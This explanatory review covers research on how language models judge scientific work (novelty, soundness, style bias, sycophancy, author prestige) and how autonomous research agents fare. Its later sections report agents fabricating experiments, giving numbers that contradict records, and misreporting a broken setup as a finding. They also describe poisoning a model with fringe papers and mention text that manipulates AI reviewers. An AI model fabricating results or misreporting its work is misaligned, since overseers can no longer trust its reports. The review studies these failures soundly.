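A poor search can still cause the opposite error. When Zyskind withheld the papers that answered 40 questions, Astra classified 42% of the questions as open in its ordinary answers.

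The gap was larger in more capable models. Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers and compared their results with their scores on a public capability index. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of the judgments and 0.81 with the size of the gap. This is partly because of how the gap is calculated. A weak model that wrongly judges that open questions have already been studied has few correct judgments for hedging to obscure, and some older models even had negative gaps. But the share of answers to the COLM questions that plainly called the question open also fell as capability rose (−0.75), so the stronger models did hedge more.

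Stronger models recall more papers, but accounting for this left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Stronger models may simply detect more partial overlaps and list them all, though nobody has tested that. Among the 16 current models, the correlation was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.89, so the trend is much less certain for them.

This bias makes new work look unoriginal. Calling evaluators "too generous" therefore describes only the optimism bias in SoundnessBench, which makes flawed work look sound. The same model could discourage a researcher from pursuing a good new question and approve a badly designed experiment. A prompt that made it stricter about everything might reduce the second error but worsen the first.

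It is unclear how much harm the hedging does. Zyskind had other language models read the answers and advise the researcher. They recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 84% of the answers that weren't plainly open and 23% of those that were. But that is reasonable advice for almost any project, and they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. No human researchers took part.

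### Building the answer from its parts

Zyskind's repair uses judgments that the model can already make:

1. The model judges, yes or no, whether anyone has studied the question.
2. It checks each cited paper separately and grades how much of the question the paper covers, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers it).
3. A fixed template states the judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work. The model writes nothing new at this step, so it can't bring the exaggeration back.

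This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly described the question as open from 8% to 95%. Across all six models, working from the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. When a model was instead asked to begin its ordinary answer with its judgment, the share was only 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the template copies a judgment whether it is right or wrong, and Astra's judgments were already right. With the shared papers, Fable 5.1 judged only 82% of the questions to be open, and 82% of its rebuilt answers were plainly open.

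A test on 30 studied and 30 open questions is more informative. The template raised the share of answers that plainly and correctly said whether the question had been studied from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet. Rewording the request to ask which published studies had addressed the question and what they found did nearly as well, with 85% and 90%, and a researcher can do that without building anything. Zyskind's worst wording was "Is this research question novel?", which produced gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

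### Grading how new an idea is

Reviewers also judge how much an idea adds to earlier work, which is harder than deciding whether anyone has already studied the idea. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Schopf and Färber converted the reviewers' scores into grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The model receives each idea with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, then grades the idea and explains why.

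The best of seven models, GPT-5, had a Macro F1 of 17.2 out of 100, averaged over the five grades, while picking grades at random would score about 18.5. The models' grades were off by an average of 0.93 to 1.04 points, compared with 0.86 for always answering 3. No model correctly gave any idea a 1, and most of their grades were 3 or 4. However, their written reasons included most of the reviewers' arguments.

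In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found that six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also tended to give middling grades. They argue that models' internal activity reflects better judgments than their answers do. To recover those judgments, they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' grade from an open model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. This raised Macro F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, depending on the model.

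Zyskind reached 24.3 without using any model's internal activity, by averaging several models' written ratings and using 215 graded examples to learn the cutoffs between grades. This suggests that part of the problem is where the models set those cutoffs. When an idea that reviewers graded 4 or 5 was randomly paired with one they graded 1 or 2, current models gave the first a higher grade about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. They can rank ideas to some extent, but their grades don't match the reviewers' scale. The internal activity may still contain information that the written ratings lack, because the classifier beat the same kind of written ratings for all four models Zyskind compared them on.

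RINoBench is also becoming too old to test new models. Zyskind estimates that current models recognise 72% of the top-graded ideas and 33% of the lowest-graded ones. In their ordinary answers, the models labelled 58% of the top-graded ideas as already studied, compared with 28% of the lowest-graded ones, possibly because they recognised the papers the ideas came from.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used newer papers and a more clear-cut comparison, pairing ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised as original with rejected papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. Six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, picked the more novel idea 80% to 87% of the time, counting ties as half. When the less novel idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a rejected paper, the range was 57% to 88%. The results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 95%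 with a sentence in the prompt stating that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and 46% without it.

Giving the models related papers helped little, and sometimes led them to judge new work unoriginal, as in Zyskind's test. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, the model reversed its correct judgment that an idea was unoriginal because none of the papers matched it.

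Models may overrate the novelty of other models' work. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), models wrote research questions from the background literature of published papers. Model judges rated these questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' original questions. Human experts preferred the original questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or too closely tied to a single source. The scoring favoured the generated questions, since only the best of five had to beat the original, but that doesn't explain why the experts disagreed.

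Model judges also differ in how generously they grade. *InsightPro* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the novelty of ideas from 11 idea-generating systems on a scale from 0 to 5. When all the systems ran on Astra, Astra's average grade for each one was 0.42 to 0.77 points higher than Opus's, perhaps because Astra favoured its own ideas. Both judges still ranked the same two systems highest and the same system last. The researchers had built the top two themselves. The judges' agreement doesn't show that human experts would rank the systems the same way.

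### Separating style from content

A model may also give an idea a high score because of how it is written. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took ideas from 600 papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding words, a grand vision, more confidence or claims of novelty. Others changed the content by removing substance, introducing a logical flaw or adding detail. A third group changed both, for example by presenting a hollow idea in an exciting way.

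Annotators checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that over 90% kept the scientific content. Only 82.5% of the most heavily hyped versions seemed equal in quality to the original.

The main measure of style bias compares each restyled version with a neutral paraphrase:

style bias = average of |score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|

For four general-purpose models, scores changed by an average of 0.57 points. This probably overstates the bias, because the formula ignores direction and so also counts random variation between runs. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.19 points, but a wordy rewrite may really be less clear. Across judging methods, changes to an idea's content or logic moved its rank more than changes to its rhetoric did.

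The more worrying test compared a good idea in plain language with a weak one presented persuasively. The four models gave the good idea the higher score 55% of the time on average, but they differed enormously. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B did so 94% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 75%, Qwen3.5-27B 63% and Llama-3.1-8B 1%. Ties counted as failures, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the model preferred the weak idea. OpenReviewer, for example, got 0% in one setting because it gave almost everything the same score.

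These results show that style can badly mislead a weak judge, but the tests included none of the strongest current models. Restyling the ideas also changed about 5% of the top-five shortlist and 16% of the top-30 shortlist.

Prompting the models to consider the influence of style raised the figure only from 55% to 57%. Ji and colleagues then trained a small model to identify the style of each text and warn the judge about it, which raised the figure to 90%. The average style bias fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the judges became much better at recognising good content, but style still affected their scores.

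### Does a narrower criterion make judgments steadier?

Asking a model how likely it is that a question has already been studied can produce a much better judgment than asking it to grade the question's novelty. Zyskind gave six models 40 studied questions and 40 open versions of them, with the same related papers for both versions. In a random pair of one studied and one open question, the models gave the studied question the higher probability of earlier study 84% of the time. They gave it the lower novelty grade only 52% of the time, about chance. The comparison favours the first measure because the answer key records whether someone has studied the question, which is what the probability estimates.

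Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) narrow the criterion in another way in *What Proves You Wrong*. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, compares proposals on the tests that could prove them wrong. Each model reads four related papers and writes a six-part proposal: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, the deciding measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis, and a result that would refute it.

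In one set of papers, one team credits a separate reasoning step with reducing invented facts in answers about long documents, while another finds that retrieving more text is enough. The winning proposal kept the amount of retrieved text equal across conditions and measured unsupported claims. Unlike the losing proposal, it also stated in advance which result would refute its hypothesis.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 200 proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the proposals in 1,200 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It picked the same winner both times in 950 pairs (79%). In the other 250, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. A second judge from a different company ranked the four models in the same order.

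Some of that consistency came from easy comparisons. The verdict was unstable in 8% of the pairs between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the top- and bottom-ranked models, but in 36% of those between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked second. Wang and colleagues didn't have Gemini judge the whole set on general quality, so their results don't show that the benchmark's narrower criterion made the verdicts steadier.

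A test on 20 cases provides better evidence that the judge, Gemini, was responding to content. The researchers either put a subtle defect in one part of the proposal or rewrote the same part without harming it. Gemini called every comparison between the original and the harmless rewrite a tie, so style alone didn't sway it here. It preferred the original to the defective version only 62% of the time.

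The refuting result, the most distinctive part of the format, rarely decided a judgment. In a closer look at 180 judgments, Gemini marked a difference in falsifiability between the proposals in only 33. Because the format requires a refuting result, nearly every proposal had an adequate one, and the differences came mainly from how feasible the experiment was and what it measured.

Three computer science undergraduates judged 90 of the pairs and often disagreed about the winner (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the students had a clear majority and Gemini's verdict was stable, Gemini agreed with the majority in 34 of 39 pairs. Lit2Test also doesn't establish whether a proposal is new. The judge sees only four papers and isn't told to look for others, so a proposal to repeat an experiment from a fifth paper could still win.

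## How do the prompt and the surrounding context change the verdict?

A model can change its verdict on a piece of research when only the text around it changes. Instructions about strictness or format mostly change how readily the model objects. Signs of who owns the idea, or of what the user believes, tend to move the verdict towards the user's view. Other material supplied with a claim can change what the model treats as established. Details that should be irrelevant, such as the author's university or the order of two proposals, often shift scores only slightly, but that can be enough to decide a borderline case.

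Most of the controlled experiments on users' beliefs use trivia questions, personal dilemmas or matters of taste. The experiments on authors' names and universities use real research papers, but mainly test old or small models.

### Instructions and the form of the request

Some prompts state how strict the evaluation should be, like the strict prompt that made GPT-5.4 reject every plan in SoundnessBench. The form of a request also affects the verdict, even when the request doesn't mention strictness.

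*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much the view implied by a user's prompt changes a model's stated confidence in a claim. A score of zero means the user's view makes no difference. In conversation, current flagship models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to +28 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). When the prompts were instructions instead, all 18 models tested became much more likely to go along with claims they would have challenged in conversation.

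A request to write up a result is an instruction of this kind. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write a journal article about an invented discovery, in which LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, recorded a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the problem. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy black hole. The researchers didn't also ask the models whether the discovery was possible, so some models may not have known that it wasn't.

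Asking a model to evaluate an idea seems safer than chatting with it about the idea. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which is about romantic advice, cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models sided with users more often when users gave conversational feedback than when the same kind of exchange was presented as an evaluation task.

### What the user seems to believe

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user instead of giving its best judgment. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, use a narrower definition that is easier to measure: changing a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. They gave about 42,600 short factual questions to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered with no opinion in the prompt, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The researchers worded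 the opinions in 21 ways, which they grouped into eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of the wording | How much the wording mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | "We think the answer is X" | Most, when the opinion was wrong |
| Confidence | "I am very sure" | A lot, mainly when the opinion was right |
| External source | A friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT said so | A lot, mainly when the opinion was right |
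| Expertise | "I am an expert in this area" | At most 2 points of accuracy |
| Hierarchy | "I will be evaluating your response" | At most 2 points |
| Social pressure | "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" | At most 2 points |
| Stake | The answer is for "a very important project" | At most 4 points |
| Consequence | "I already submitted my response" | At most 4 points |

Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. The wording with the largest effect presented the opinion as shared and then asked what "we" think. When the opinion was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%, while no other wording cut it by more than 16 percentage points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, since a model asked what "we" think could reasonably repeat what "we" have just said.

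*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models responded to a user's opinion but hardly at all to the user's stated level of expertise.

These results don't apply directly to judging research, because the questions came from trivia and science exams and the models had to answer in a word or phrase without reasoning. But the models were much easier to sway on difficult questions. In science and technology, a wrong opinion made them abandon 11% of their correct answers to the easiest questions and 47% of those to the hardest. Judging new research is probably more like answering the hardest questions.

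*BASIL* (2025) points out that a model isn't always being sycophantic when it changes its answer to follow the user, because the user's opinion may be valid evidence. Across all the science and technology questions, models corrected 47% of their wrong answers when the user gave a correct opinion, and changed 16% of their right answers to wrong ones when the user gave a wrong opinion.

### Does it help to ask for independent judgment?

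In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested this on social and moral situations, using nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote eight versions of each prompt. One was neutral, one asked the model to judge independently, and six added a line in which the user sounded, for example, confident or upset.

One set of prompts contained statements based on unsupported assumptions, such as a person's certainty that someone else doesn't care what they have to say. The model had to agree or disagree. Another set came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The table shows how the share of responses that sided with the user changed from the neutral version:

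| Added to the prompt | Unsupported statements | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for reassurance | +22 points | +15 points |
| The user expresses distress | −1 | +5 |
| The prompt asks for independent judgment | −20 | −4 |

Asking for independent judgment therefore reduced agreement a lot on the statements but only a little on the conflicts. Two other wordings of the request had similar effects. But in both sets, siding with the user always counted as sycophantic, so a model that always disagreed with the user would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show whether the request would also make a model reject true claims.

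Huang and colleagues also measured how often a model's verdict differed between any two of the eight versions. Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts differed in 23% of pairs on the unsupported statements. A low figure can also come from a model that always sides with the user, since its verdicts would never differ.

### Newer models and leading questions

Newer models resist some leading questions and give way to others. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Despite the title, the test used 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models had to answer yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so that a model's own preference for one of them would cancel out. These are the average rates of agreement:

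| Question | Neutral wording | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Luna is the better choice | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Whether to go with Luna | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On the first question, adding "right?" tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. But saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that the models were responding to the form of the sentence and not to the user's wish for approval. If so, the newer models' lower agreement after "right?" isn't a sign that they resist users who want approval.

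The neutral question used for comparison also affects the result. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points in the last row of the table but by only about 1 point in the middle row. An experiment with a single neutral wording could therefore make the same models look either resistant to pressure or unaffected by it, depending on the wording chosen.

There is much less evidence on how beliefs affect judgments of actual research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested two AI referees on real ICLR 2025 submissions and found that they favoured prestigious institutions and were swayed by confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. This suggests that an author's confidence can affect a review, but the rebuttals were replies to the referee, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user gives an opinion before asking for a review.

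### Material supplied with the claim

Adding a few documents and instructions can make a model give badly wrong scientific answers without retraining. Collins and colleagues showed this with GPT-5.1 on two physics topics. For each topic, they uploaded ten papers from viXra, a website for research outside the mainstream, and told the model to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two experts then marked its answers for correctness.

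One topic was the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism and which no accepted theory can predict. When asked whether the constant could be derived from the most efficient way of packing objects, the ordinary model answered that there was no theoretical basis for this, while the altered version answered yes. The two experts gave the ordinary model's answer 7 and 8 out of 10, and both gave the altered version's answer zero. The altered version also scored close to zero on the other questions, including basic ones about gravitational waves.

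Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and setting up the model took a few more. A new user wouldn't be able to see that anything had changed. This matters for research assistants that answer from uploaded papers, because the quality of their answers depends on who chose the papers and what instructions came with them.

Collins and colleagues changed the papers and the instructions together, so their demonstration doesn't show how much damage the papers would do alone. They also tested answers to questions, not reviews. In Zyskind's experiment on novelty, which is closer to ordinary reviewing, a single closely related paper was enough to make models hedge about whether a question was new.

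Text in a submission can also manipulate AI reviewers, a problem described in the Science News report *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026).

### Names, universities and order

Models often give the same paper a higher score when its author seems more prestigious. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They invented an author for each paper and changed one detail at a time.

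All nine models favoured highly ranked universities, but by very different amounts. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the version from a highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the version from a lower-ranked one in 7%. The rest were ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at top venues over those with none. The effects of gender were smaller and went in both directions.

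Some reviews mentioned the author's university as a reason. One said, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

Whole-number scores can hide a consistent preference. Ministral 8B gave both versions of an accepted paper the same score in 94% of comparisons. The researchers then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. By this measure, the version with the highly ranked university scored higher in 69% of comparisons, and the version with the lower-ranked one in 27%. A difference of a hundredth of a point was enough to count as higher, so these percentages show the direction of the bias but not its size.

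University affiliation had a modest effect on decisions. With a highly ranked university, the model QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the bar for acceptance, compared with 17.5% with a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the bar with the highly ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found smaller effects in GPT-4o-mini. They collected 402,500 responses about ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. When the model acted as an editor, papers scored about 1% lower if they came from one of two little-known state universities rather than Harvard or Stanford. When it acted as a specialist reviewer, the difference was 0.6%.

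The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when an author was named than when the paper was anonymous, a large drop given that the overall rejection rate was 6.7%. Gender and race changed scores by at most 0.3% on average, but women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*, so few were close to rejection. The author's status might matter more for weaker papers.

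Removing authors' names from a paper may not make it anonymous. GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because it had learned about the work from earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

Neither experiment compared different reviewer personas. The strict prompt in SoundnessBench combined a persona with instructions to be strict, so the results with that prompt don't isolate the persona's effect.

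Order can matter more than any of these details, as it did for some of the models in *TASTE*.

### How good is the usual advice?

Common advice for getting honest criticism from a model is to present the idea as someone else's, start a fresh conversation and ask for competing hypotheses. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), a guide by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, uses versions of all three. The guide recommends a new account, or at least turning off the model's memory. Its prompt doesn't reveal whose work the project is, and asks the model for several hypotheses about it with a probability for each. The guide doesn't report a controlled test of this prompt, but other researchers have tested parts of the advice.

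Some evidence supports the advice to start a fresh conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that earlier exchanges with a user can make a model more sycophantic. However, its test of agreement used requests for personal advice and measured whether the model would tell users they had done something wrong.

The evidence for presenting an idea as someone else's is more mixed. *When Truth Is Overridden* found more sycophancy when an opinion was stated in the first person than when it was attributed to a third party. But in the experiment by Seo and colleagues, a wrong answer attributed to an expert misled models more than one introduced with "I think" or one attributed to ChatGPT. Howell and colleagues' results also suggest that leaving the author out is better than naming somebody else.

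None of these experiments directly compares "I wrote this" with "a colleague wrote this". Believing an idea is different from having written it, so tests of belief only partly show how authorship affects the verdict.

Asking a neutral question seems to reduce sycophancy more than attributing the opinion to someone else. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable issues about hobbies, relationships and health. It compared questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, with statements, such as that al dente is better. Language models graded the responses for sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Questions produced almost none, while statements produced much more, especially when the user sounded convinced.

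The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy caused by the statements. Rewriting a statement as a question before the model answered worked best, particularly when a separate model did the rewriting. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped less, and changing "I" to "the user" helped least. Some of the advantage of questions may come from how sycophancy was scored, because a question contains no opinion to flatter. Still, a researcher can easily ask whether an experiment supports a conclusion instead of stating that it does.

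None of these experiments tests the advice to ask for competing hypotheses. The closest evidence is Zyskind's finding that a model's estimate of the probability that someone had studied a question was much more informative than its novelty grade. That supports asking for the probability of something specific, but it doesn't show that listing several hypotheses helps. The guide's prompt also mentions that some people "have been fooled" into thinking they are doing novel research, which might make a model quicker to reject good work as well as bad.

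### Better judgment or a different threshold?

Testing whether a new prompt helps a model tell good work from bad requires examples of both, but many experiments on sycophancy include only claims the model should reject or questions with no right answer.

Where the evidence covers both right and wrong opinions, the wording of an opinion mostly seems to change how readily models accept it. The "we" wording led models to abandon more correct answers than any other wording when the opinion was wrong, but also to fix more mistakes when it was right. "I am not very sure" had the least influence in both cases. Parikh's test covers both options in every decision, so a higher rate of agreement means only that a model answers yes more often.

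Asking for independent judgment or turning a claim into a question might help a model tell sound claims from unsound ones, but neither *SyPS* nor *Ask Don't Tell* can show this. The *SyPS* results above come only from situations that called for disagreement, and the questions in *Ask Don't Tell* had no clear answers.

The evidence is better for changes that make the task more specific. Examples from earlier sections are Zyskind's request for the studies that had addressed a question, the 978-line prompt for checking astrophysics papers, and the "flawed" option in Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, which helped Opus 5 but had a drawback for other models.

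Hiding authors' names could also help the reviewer tell sound papers from unsound ones, by removing a cue that doesn't affect whether the experiments support the conclusion. In Howell and colleagues' test, names made the reviewer more lenient overall, which shifts its threshold, and gave some papers an advantage over others with identical content, which can put papers in the wrong order. The test contained no papers known to be unsound, so it is still unknown whether anonymous papers would get more accurate verdicts.

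## What happens when an automated research system relies on such judgments?

A research system that works alone and approves a flawed plan will run the experiment and write up the results, whereas a scientist who gets the same bad advice in a conversation can ignore it. Researchers have examined only a few such autonomous runs closely. The agents in them did most of the programming well but often misjudged their own designs and results. Even when a problem was spotted, the agent didn't always fix it. In one study, a model reviewer repeatedly rejected an agent's drafts, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

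### Where a system judges its own work

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a fairly typical system. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the thinking between them, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The work depended on judgments at four points:

1. Choosing an idea. One agent combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, and Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the ideas using four different prompts.
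2. Approving a design. Two agents turned an idea into hypotheses and then into a detailed plan, with only high-level approval from a person.
3. Reading the results. An evaluation agent checked whether the experiment had followed the plan and whether the statistics were valid.
4. Deciding that the work is finished. The same agent judged whether the results offered enough insight for a paper.

People still made some of the important decisions. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote the source papers about quality and feasibility before choosing the final ideas. Trehan and Chopra also stopped most of the failed experiments themselves, so an agent designed to revise failed projects rarely ran.

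Without those people, the system would have had only the models' judgments. Agents are not very good at ranking their own proposals. In Kanke's study, they tended to give the top rank to whichever experiment they had written first.

### What gets through a weak filter

Suppose a system generates 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound, and a model decides which ones to run. The share of approved proposals that are sound depends on how many were sound to begin with, known as the *base rate*:

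share sound after filtering = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of sound proposals the model approves, and f is the share of flawed ones it approves. With the standard prompt, the 12 models that Ho and colleagues tested in SoundnessBench approved an average of 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of flawed ones. With the strict prompt, they approved 36.2% and 19.9%.

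The base rate of 20% is an assumption, so the table also shows what happens if half of the proposals are sound:

| Sound proposals out of 100 | Prompt | Approved | Sound ones approved | Share sound | Sound ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Standard | 78 | 18 | 24% | 2 |
| 20 | Strict | 23 | 7 | 31% | 13 |
| 50 | Standard | 83 | 46 | 55% | 4 |
| 50 | Strict | 28 | 18 | 65% | 32 |

With the standard prompt, the filter raises the share of sound proposals only from 20% to 24%. The models approve 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of flawed ones, a ratio of 1.24, so their approval is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. With the strict prompt, the ratio rises to 1.82, but the models reject most of the sound proposals.

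The share of sound proposals matters more than the choice of prompt. If half of a system's proposals were sound, it would do better with no filter than a system with 20% sound proposals would do with either prompt.

A lab could choose a better model than the average one. Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt would approve about 35 of the 100 proposals, and 13 of those would be sound (37%). The human researchers who judged part of SoundnessBench would do much better. At their rates, about 18 proposals would pass and 12 of those would be sound (64%), though this comparison is rough.

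### Four attempts at a paper

Trehan and Chopra's system pursued four ideas, and three failed. One failed plan combined a *world model*, which learns to predict how an environment will change, with a search through possible future actions. An expert was concerned about how much computation this would take, but the planning agents never addressed the concern. The system recommended running the project within six hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which was not feasible. When the run had completed only 1% of its training steps, Claude Code replaced the planned method with a simpler one.

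The experiment also used only one *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices during training. Results can vary from seed to seed, so a single run can't show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. The agents did too little to ensure statistical validity, despite clear instructions.

In another case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established results, which would make almost any method look good by comparison.

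According to Trehan and Chopra, some of these misjudgments occurred because the evaluating models relied on reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. The reports emphasised positive signs, so a model reading them could miss even an obvious failure.

The fourth idea became a paper on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one. One of the three AI reviewers gave it a 6, a "strong accept", and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer and the other two AI reviewers each gave it a 4 and criticised its narrow scope or limited comparisons.

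The acceptance is weak evidence that the system could have judged the paper alone, because a person had to point out that some of the experiment's output was degenerate, and people also toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. The study used models from 2025 and covered only four ideas, so it shows what kinds of mistakes such systems make but not how often.

### Good reviews, badly used

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables.

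Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credits. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could send drafts to a *subagent*, a separate instance of the model that saw only the paper and a conference review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also found many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised. For example, both the subagent and the human authors objected that the traits in the personas paper were hand-picked, and that the tables paper had tried a few signals without success and wrongly concluded that no such signal could work.

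The agents responded to these criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers could pass as "honest". They rarely redesigned their experiments, partly because the reviews listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones and the agents gave them all similar weight.

The agents also gave too much weight to the most favourable review. One of the three outside reviewing tools available to them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other two tools and the subagent were much more critical, but both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports.

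Kirgis and colleagues also tried to make the agents explore several approaches. The agents couldn't start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, so the limit was only as reliable as the subagent's judgment. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents were at fault, but this case doesn't show that the reviewer was reliable. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4 did reject everything under SoundnessBench's strict prompt.

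The agents' judgment was sometimes good. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to overturn the tables paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the results didn't support. The researchers found no significant evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

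### Mistaking a broken set-up for a discovery

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

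*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next month's test met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

They also preferred their own output to better human work. This *self-preference* is a particular problem for a system that improves its work by comparing versions, because the system may discard a better alternative. Self-preference also makes a first attempt look good enough to keep.

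An evaluator that reads only the finished paper cannot detect some failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, on questions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the papers that failed the check described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

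A convincing account of an experiment that never happened could easily get a good review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and people then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five papers by autonomous agents as borderline or better for a workshop. The reviewers saw only the papers, and nobody had calibrated their ratings against human decisions.

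### When the verdict becomes the target

An evaluator's scores become less trustworthy when a system uses them to choose what to keep. Suppose a system writes 20 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. That draft is probably better than average, but the evaluator has probably overrated it, because a draft that is scored too high by mistake is more likely to be kept.

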